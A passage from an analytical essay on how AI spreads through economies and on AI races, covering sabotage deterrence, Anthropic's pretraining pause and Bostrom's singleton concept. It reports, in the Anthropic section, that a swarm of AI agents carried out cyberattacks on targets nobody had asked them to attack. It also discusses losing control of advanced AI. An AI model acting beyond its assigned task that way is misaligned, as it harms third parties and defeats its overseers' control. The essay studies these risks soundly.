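Narayanan and Kapoor applied this way of thinking to AI in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. In Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit:

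1. Researchers develop a new model or method.
2. Companies turn it into products that work reliably.
3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and professions change to suit them.

A better model shortens the first stage but helps much less with the last. American air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that AI often speeds up a step that was not the bottleneck. In law, for example, both sides can use it to fight harder, which leaves clients no better off.

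They separate deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which changes what people do. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 12 percent of doctors reported asking AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. These figures describe much weaker models than today's, and Sandberg's S-curve would predict a low number in the first year whether the later rise is fast or slow.

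Their position on self-improving AI has shifted a little. In 2025 they argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the machine, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. That exception is the main case in which adoption would fail to restrain a leader, so people who fear dominance and people who accept the framework disagree mostly about how likely it is.

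### Who read the forums?

All of these modern arguments can be explained without the Extropians. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the theory of how innovations spread, which sociologists developed decades before the list existed, and name Ding as a further influence. Ding drew on economic historians such as David. He certainly knew the opposing view, because he wrote a report on China's AI strategy for Bostrom's institute in 2018, while Sandberg worked there, but this doesn't show that he took anything from the 1998 comments. More also borrowed from economics when he cited the slow payoff from computers, so a common source best explains the resemblance.

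Alexander, a LessWrong veteran, is the exception. He wrote his essay to explain which assumptions people who talk of a "race" had taken from the transhumanists. Other critics know the forums' tradition mainly as something to argue against. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, open the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) by tracing today's AI debate to Vinge, and call it a scandal that "this dream of the '90s is still alive". Their view that AI will not free anyone from the need for bureaucracy is close to More's. The forums' successors thus dropped More's objection, and outsiders later raised it again, usually without naming him.

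### If AI does the adopting

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner disputed an assumption behind all these arguments, that people have to do the work of adopting AI. He expected that the tools of the time would need a lot of tedious integration, but that a later AI could join a company as a remote worker does, with its own account and a list of tasks, and companies already know how to use remote workers. He thought the economic effect might therefore arrive in a jump, because companies would still be integrating the older tools when the new kind of AI made that work unnecessary.

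The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can. If a task is hard to automate, somebody can pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run. The blogger knows of no reason this would fail for any task, "including manage other AIs". An earlier forum post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, but argues that it could still change human life more than any other technology has.

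This is a good reply to the part of More's objection about skill and training, and new firms make the reply stronger. An old insurance company may need years to reorganise, but a new competitor with AI staff could take its customers without reorganising anything. Electrification worked partly like this, since owners found it easier to build a new factory than to convert an old one.

The reply is weaker where the delay comes from authority. An AI that can run an airport still needs permission to do so, and an AI lawyer can't make a court sit sooner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe the belief that superintelligence would simply sweep such obstacles away as technological determinism, and in November 2026 they founded a research organisation to study these obstacles. But frightened governments can remove legal obstacles quickly. During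 the Second World War, American carmakers switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft within months. A state that believed its rival was about to win might do something similar with AI, and stop letting More's slow organisations move slowly.

### Use, productivity and revenue

The available figures show that many people use AI, but most use it lightly. In slides for a World Bank conference in 2025, Narayanan reported that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The slides put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which follows from the formula above if AI improves the work done with it by 25 percent. If people used the same tools for half their working hours, the gain would be 12.5 percent.

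AI use varies widely between countries. The European Union's statistical office found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent the year before. The share was about 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania. Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI in late 2025. The United States, which has the leading laboratories, ranked 24th with 28 percent. So the inventor is not the widest user, at least by share of working-age people. But Ding's mechanism needs a large economy as well as wide use, so it does not imply that the Emirates will overtake the United States as a great power.

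Studies of AI's effect on productivity have found larger gains in a single job than across several occupations or whole firms. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that workers in eleven Danish occupations saved about 3 percent of their time, while their pay and hours barely changed. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed executives in four rich countries. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

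Later observers give a similar impression, though with less data. In September, Lambert's *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" because most people have gained no tangible new goods from it. In November, the historian Lee Vinsel told a conference in Wisconsin that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", according to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026).

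Revenue growth is evidence to the contrary. In July 2026, Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year, about six times what it had been a year earlier. Hardly any product has grown so fast at that size, and businesses don't usually keep paying for tools they don't use. Part of the explanation is that the spending is concentrated among programmers, who were early and heavy users. A software company can adopt a programming tool without getting regulatory approval or remodeling its offices.

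Revenue also measures only what the inventors collect. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers. But Nordhaus studied companies that sold their inventions to anyone who would pay and soon faced competitors, so his estimate is weak evidence about what an owner would gain by withholding an invention and using it alone.

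### The Remote Labor Index

The best test of whether AI could do the adopting itself is whether it can finish whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure this, using 240 freelance projects that skilled people had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, games and data analysis. A typical project had taken about eleven hours and cost $200. Human judges compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best AI agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

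Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both released about two months earlier, scored about 21 percent.

This kind of progress can affect adoption abruptly. Suppose a client pays $10 for an AI to attempt a $200 project and $30 for someone to check the result, and hires a professional if the AI fails.

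| AI's success rate | Average cost per project | Compared with hiring a professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $235 | 18% dearer |
| 21% | $198 | About the same |
| 41.3% | $157 | 21% cheaper |

Trying the AI first saves the client money only if it succeeds more than 20 percent of the time. A company that sensibly refused to use AI agents in 2025 might, by the same reasoning, adopt them in 2026 if their success rate had risen past that threshold. Surveys of the past three years would not show such a change, so the weak productivity figures are poor evidence about the next three.

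More's defenders can point out that each project in the index comes with a finished brief and all the necessary files, and that Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, cooperating with a team or handling physical objects. More expected those activities to slow a superintelligence down. AI has become much better at work that an organisation has already prepared for an outsider, but it is still unclear how quickly organisations can prepare the rest.

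### American and Chinese policies

Both governments now treat adoption as a goal in its own right. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is best known for promising dominance, but it identifies the bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations". It proposes places where firms can test AI under relaxed rules, common standards for industries such as health care and farming, and training for workers. Outside its own agencies, the federal government leaves companies to decide whether to adopt AI.

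In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public administration. The plan did not explain how officials would measure use. Targets like these can speed up adoption, but they also reward officials for installing systems that nobody needs. In early 2025, many Chinese city governments and hospitals announced within weeks of each other that they had installed DeepSeek's models, which counts as deployment rather than diffusion.

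Ding told The Wire China that political leaders fixate on the wrong things, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his research as finding that China is much worse at this than people commonly assume. Current figures for AI cannot settle whether that is still true. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population, while Microsoft's estimate for China was about 16 percent of working-age people. Microsoft can't see much of a market that mostly uses Chinese products, and the agency counts anyone who has ever used the technology.

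China installed about 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Max More had predicted that a superintelligence would change the physical world slowly unless robotics was already advanced when it arrived. Even if American laboratories build one first, China may have more of the robots that could carry out the superintelligence's plans.

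## Would rivals let one side gain a decisive lead?

Besides copying a leader's models or installing more robots, a state that expected a rival to gain permanent control over it could spy, sabotage, threaten or strike first. In his replies to the commentators of September 1998, Vinge described two states with military programmes to build superintelligence, both believing that the first to succeed would win permanently. They watch each other ever more closely, the race speeds up, and in its final hours both take "very big chances". Vinge thought this could be "a real extinction event", and he counted a hard takeoff during an arms race among the few developments that would be truly deadly.

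Even if no lead in AI would let its holder rule the world, the two states in this story could think it possible and act recklessly enough to kill everyone.

### Sandberg's conditions and the atomic monopoly

Sandberg thought that a technology would let its first owner dominate everybody else only if it met four conditions:

1. **Unstoppable.** No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
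2. **Prevention.** The owner is far enough ahead to keep others from developing the same technology or a competing one.
3. **Detection.** The owner can find out about such attempts.
4. **Willingness.** The owner is clearly prepared to use the technology for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

His example of a technology that failed the test was the atomic bomb. Only the United States had the bomb between July 1945 and August 1949, yet it could not control development elsewhere. Declassified records show that the monopoly met none of the conditions.

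The United States had too few atomic bombs to make the weapon unstoppable. It had nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The committee also concluded that the attack would not keep the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe and the Middle East.

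The United States also failed to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It tried to buy up the world's uranium ore, and in 1946 it proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and mined ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States detected the bomb too late for the information to be useful. On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. It had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

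Some prominent people wanted to exploit America's atomic monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack. President Truman rejected preventive war. Stalin evidently did not expect an atomic attack, since he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, before he had a bomb of his own.

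The history supports Sandberg on nuclear weapons, but the early bombs were a weak test because a country with thousands of missiles and no nuclear-armed opponent could have demanded far more. Shulman and Armstrong, two researchers who studied AI risks, argued in a 2011 abstract that an AI monopoly might last where the nuclear one did not. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so even a rival with excellent spies needed four years to catch up. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of weapons. They wrote that a lead of one generation would probably not be enough to disarm a nuclear power safely, but that a lead of many generations might be.

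They also saw why the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a risk of extinction. Its physicists wondered whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between giving up the bomb and accepting a serious chance of killing everyone. Someone might have to make that kind of choice with AI. An accident would endanger all of humanity, while only one state would gain from being first, so each state has a reason to take more risk than it would if all the harm fell on it alone.

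This gives states stronger reasons for a treaty on AI than they had for one on nuclear weapons. But Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which are easier to hide than uranium plants. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. So far, the largest AI sites have been harder to hide than Shulman and Armstrong expected. They are plainly visible in satellite photographs, though the photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing.

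### Gubrud's arms race without a winner

Mark Gubrud agreed with Sandberg that no state was likely to get a decisive lead, but did not find this reassuring. In his 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that speeding up a project becomes very expensive, so a country that spent enormous sums would still gain only a few years on its closest rivals. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack for most of that time. He also doubted that democratic politicians would have the nerve to attack a large power that had not provoked them. But rivals would fear such a lead and want to rule it out, which Gubrud called "ultimately the most compelling reason" to expect an arms race.

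He expected the race to be unstable because assemblers can copy themselves. If they did so every fifteen minutes, a country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, or outnumbered 16 to 1. Waiting to see whether the other side was really arming would be too dangerous. Once both had armed, their smallest weapons would be so close together in the oceans and in orbit that one side could destroy the other's before an order to fire back arrived. States would also sneak insect-sized devices into each other's territory to disable missiles, and it would be hard to say whether this was spying or war.

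The pressure to go first is stronger when the doubling time is shorter. Gubrud recognised that an industry run entirely by AI could also copy itself, though much more slowly than assemblers. If robot factories doubled their output every six months, a country that started a week late would be only about 3 percent behind its rival, and it could use that week to find out what the rival was doing. AI research resembles his assemblers more closely than robot factories do. A week's delay gives a laboratory's rival a lead of about 5 percent when abilities double every three months, but over 40 percent when they double every two weeks. Gubrud's argument is therefore weak at the present pace but would become strong in a hard takeoff.

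His remedy was to agree on inspections and limits before any race began, because countries at peace accept foreign monitors more easily than countries that are already arming. He admitted that arms control has few supporters before a race, since the public backs it mainly out of fear of war.

### How a race affects safety

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of the fear of losing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

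A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one team leads the next by Δ in capability and everyone knows it. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it has to work out when the second team would try to overtake.

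1. To win, the second team must make up the gap of Δ by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must go just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and since a safe win is worth 1, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that at 1 − *e*. Holding back is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
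4. Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25, so the second team would cut its precautions and win.

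| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A close race is the most dangerous kind in this model, because only a comfortable lead lets the leader be careful. This is a problem for people who welcome copying as a protection against dominance, because rivals who stay a few months apart can't rule one another but all have a reason to be less careful.

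Complete copying might remove the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that publish every finding immediately. No laboratory can get ahead by hurrying, because each discovery helps all of them equally, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real laboratories take months to copy each other, which leaves plenty of time to profit from being first.

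Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities can range twice as widely as their safety, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to weigh the small average gain from cutting them against the extra risk. This result poses a problem for arms control, which depends on countries knowing what the others are doing. However, the model leaves out the main use of monitoring, which is to enforce agreements, because its teams cannot make any.

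*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the model a disaster hurts everyone equally, so no team can hope to survive its own mistake. Each team chooses its level of safety once and learns nothing along the way, although the main reason to slow down is to learn how to make AI safer. The teams also agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas in reality the team that worries least will cut the most corners and may win for that reason. The model includes no theft or sabotage, and it assumes that the first team to finish gets the prize. It also assumes that the losers accept the result, which Sandberg doubted.

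People seem to behave somewhat as the model predicts. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Risk tolerance alone did not explain who chose unsafe moves. Players also responded to what their opponent did, tended to keep playing as they had begun, and feared falling behind. This suggests that cautious people may also take risks in a race, though a game with small stakes can't show how a government would behave.

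### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can achieve superintelligence. They reason that a rival close to superintelligence will either gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of its AI, and that both could be fatal to everybody else. Since each state can expect to be sabotaged, none has much reason to seek a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes the position of the great powers.

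A state could begin with spying and go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, it could attack data centres and power stations openly, first with software and then with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to one another so that nobody escalates by mistake. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and letting rivals verify what happens inside them.

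AI in its present form runs in huge buildings full of chips, which makes it easy to stop, at least physically. By Sandberg's conditions, this is a good reason to doubt that it could become a dominant technology. But rivals must themselves meet his condition on detection by finding out in time that a project is close to success.

Critics have focused on this weakness. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), pointed out that, unlike a nuclear attack, an intolerable AI project has no clear threshold that everyone can recognise. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), added that a breakthrough in methods might need no visible buildup of chips. A government could miss a real threat or bomb a harmless project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that a state could reliably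 cripple a determined rival's programme, or would risk war with a nuclear power to try.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always worked under uncertainty, and that fully automated AI research is a reasonable line to draw because it would need a lot of computing power. AI companies are also poorly protected against spies. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get states to negotiate inspections that would make sabotage unnecessary.

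The recent evidence on detection supports the critics. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. It might learn that a company had automated much of its research, but it could hardly tell whether a decisive lead was one month or two years away.

The nuclear record also gives little reason to expect rivals to intervene. In 1963 President Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. Moscow was not interested, Johnson's administration decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. The Americans held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But they did not think a Chinese bomb would let China rule them, so they might have acted differently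 with more at stake.

Israel did attack in 1981, bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and foreign governments discovered most of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The bombing delayed one route to a bomb but made the next harder to detect. A company or state that expected attacks on its data centres might likewise scatter them, bury them or rely more on methods that need fewer chips.

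Sabotage could also make the leader more careless. In the race model, an attack that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, with enmity still at 0.5, raises the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.8. Sabotage makes the world safer only if it stops the leader's project altogether, slows both sides, or frightens them into an agreement.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that calling AI development a race might do harm even if nobody was racing. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for precautions and see less point in cooperating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that racing to build superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe, and that the accompanying secrecy makes public debate harder. Officials might accept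 a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

The best historical case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had at most a few dozen launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and passed the American number around the end of the 1960s. The false alarm, which Soviet leaders had encouraged by boasting, was one of several causes of the buildup.

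A race can also continue after the rival has dropped out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but the others continued working on it.

Public opinion is weaker evidence, because most people surveyed have probably never thought about the subject and they don't make the decisions. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave about 2,000 Americans different short texts about an AI arms race with China. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that their country should invest more to avoid falling behind and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Reading about the danger of war made people slightly more favourable to cooperation.

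A more important question is whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of this, and that American companies and officials were using the supposed race to argue against regulation. China's official plans do emphasise using AI throughout the economy more than building a superintelligence first. But outsiders couldn't see a secret programme, and a government that at first ignored the race might join it after years of hearing that the winner would dominate. In *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei, Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Gubrud would have answered in 1997 that China would try to prevent it.

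Companies also speed up because they expect others to, as Altman did when he proposed OpenAI. By July 2026, each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

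### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work among their staff. Democracies would then agree on limits to the speed of progress, and after that try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Musk and Altman responded favourably, but it objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

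On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Amodei announced his own delay on 30 November, as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving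 AI. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately used the same group's takeoff model.

| Measure | Estimate by | Median or central effect |
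|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, of nearly all office work 4 weeks later |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence 126 days later |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research 2 months later, of nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later |

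The six weeks amount to a delay of two or three days because Anthropic's staff and existing AI models keep looking for better methods, which they can apply when training begins in January. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model and slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Even so, laboratories would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

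Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the size of the delay. With a six-week delay, Anthropic could lose a good deal of revenue and, for a while, its first place. But if the leader is three months ahead in the abilities that would matter for dominance, a setback of two or three days reduces that lead by only about 3 percent. The decision is therefore weak evidence about Sandberg's condition on willingness, because the leader accepted a commercial cost for the sake of safety but did not give up the chance of a decisive lead.

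Gan's calculations suggest why one company can achieve so little by slowing down alone. In his example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, because each still gains by arriving first. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, and the comparison is more informative than the figures.

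Outsiders also can't easily check what a company has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle such questions, but no foreign government has comparable access. A Chinese official has little reason to rely on an American company's word.

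Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supports talks with China but wants to keep the export controls on chips, the current policy closest to Sandberg's condition on prevention. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to stop its research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries.

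If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The two states' situation would then resemble Vinge's story. It is probably too late for the companies to follow Gubrud's advice to arrange inspections before the race begins, but it may not be too late for the governments, since the White House and Beijing took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A slowdown would require more than a hotline, which lets each side choose what to report, because each would have to let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres.

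## Is a single world power something to want or to fear?

If international inspectors could enter every large data centre and switch off anything that broke an agreed limit, the AI race would end. Whoever commanded the inspectors would also have power over every government on Earth. They would be close to what Bostrom called a singleton, which he saw reasons both to want and to fear.

### From a "power" to a "world order"

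The standard definition of a singleton comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a footnote describes as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. The Extropians archive shows that the idea is at least four years older than those remarks. On 8 September 1998, in a reply to Yudkowsky, Bostrom repeated a definition he had already written. A singleton was a power without external competition, "constrained only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". He linked to a paper on the subject that he called bulky and very unfinished.

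Yudkowsky had taken a singleton to mean the end of competition. Bostrom replied that a singleton could let its inhabitants compete as savagely as animals do, if it chose to. On 22 November Bostrom wrote that he was still looking for a good definition. He explained that a singleton might contain many independent minds. The concept had more to do with "global efficiency", without specifying what the world would be efficient at. One possibility was letting everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

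Hanson thought Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. On that reading, efficiency is a poor definition, because even a world in which one tyrant owns everything can be Pareto optimal. Anything his subjects gained would come from him.

| Date | What makes something a singleton | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
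| September 1998 | It faces no external competition | A permanent one will form fairly soon |
| November 1998 | It makes the world efficient as a whole, perhaps with many independent minds inside it | None given |
| 2005 | It is the only decision-making agency at the highest level, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory | Life from Earth will eventually form one, more likely than not |

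By 2005 Bostrom had made the forecast much weaker. He now said that a single world power would emerge "eventually" rather than in the near future, and that it might be permanent if surveillance and mind control were good enough. He had also expanded his definition to include the power to defeat internal threats.

The examples of singletons now included a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could also be a singleton, if enough people adopted it and could enforce it. Even a convergence of values among all advanced cultures would count. Bostrom had already suggested in *Predictions from Philosophy?* in 1997 that superintelligences in every advanced civilisation might reach the same conclusions, which could explain why none of them had colonised our part of space.

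The breadth of the term "singleton" confuses the debate. Supporters usually describe the benefits of reliable cooperation, while opponents usually describe the dangers of a ruler, and both can be right. A good argument for enforceable treaties doesn't justify letting one company or country win the AI race.

### Empty stars and harmful evolution

Bostrom's case for a singleton is that some problems may be impossible to solve while several independent powers remain at the top. His first example is arms races, and his second comes from a paper that Hanson announced on the Extropians list in March 1998.

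*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who travel from star to star, build a colony at each, and launch new ships from there. Nobody can enforce property rights over stars that nobody has reached. So the settlers at the frontier will eventually be those with the highest average speed, whatever else they value.

A small difference in how soon groups launch their next ships is enough to decide which group reaches new stars first. Suppose stars are ten light years apart and all ships travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One group strips each new star system as quickly as it can and launches its next ships after five years. A more careful group needs ten. The hasty group advances ten light years every 25 years, and the careful group does so every 30. After 3,000 years, the hasty group's frontier is 1,200 light years out and the careful group's is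 1,000, and the hasty group has reached every new star first. A singleton could prevent this by deciding who may settle where.

How much the race would waste depends on whether settlers can keep turning extra resources into extra speed. If launching ships takes only a small part of a star system's resources, even hasty settlers could send the ships first and use the rest to live well. The model would then show who leads at the frontier without implying that life behind it was miserable. Hanson (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter on the "rapacious hardscrapple frontier" and argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

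A third reason for a singleton is that evolution may favour traits nobody wants. In another paper, Bostrom imagined uploaded minds that compete for work and gradually give up hobbies, friendships and finally consciousness, because those who keep them earn less. A singleton could change which traits evolution favours. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, had argued against this idea in late 1998. He thought a uniform civilisation would be highly unstable, because some part of it would mutate and spread through the rest "like a brush fire".

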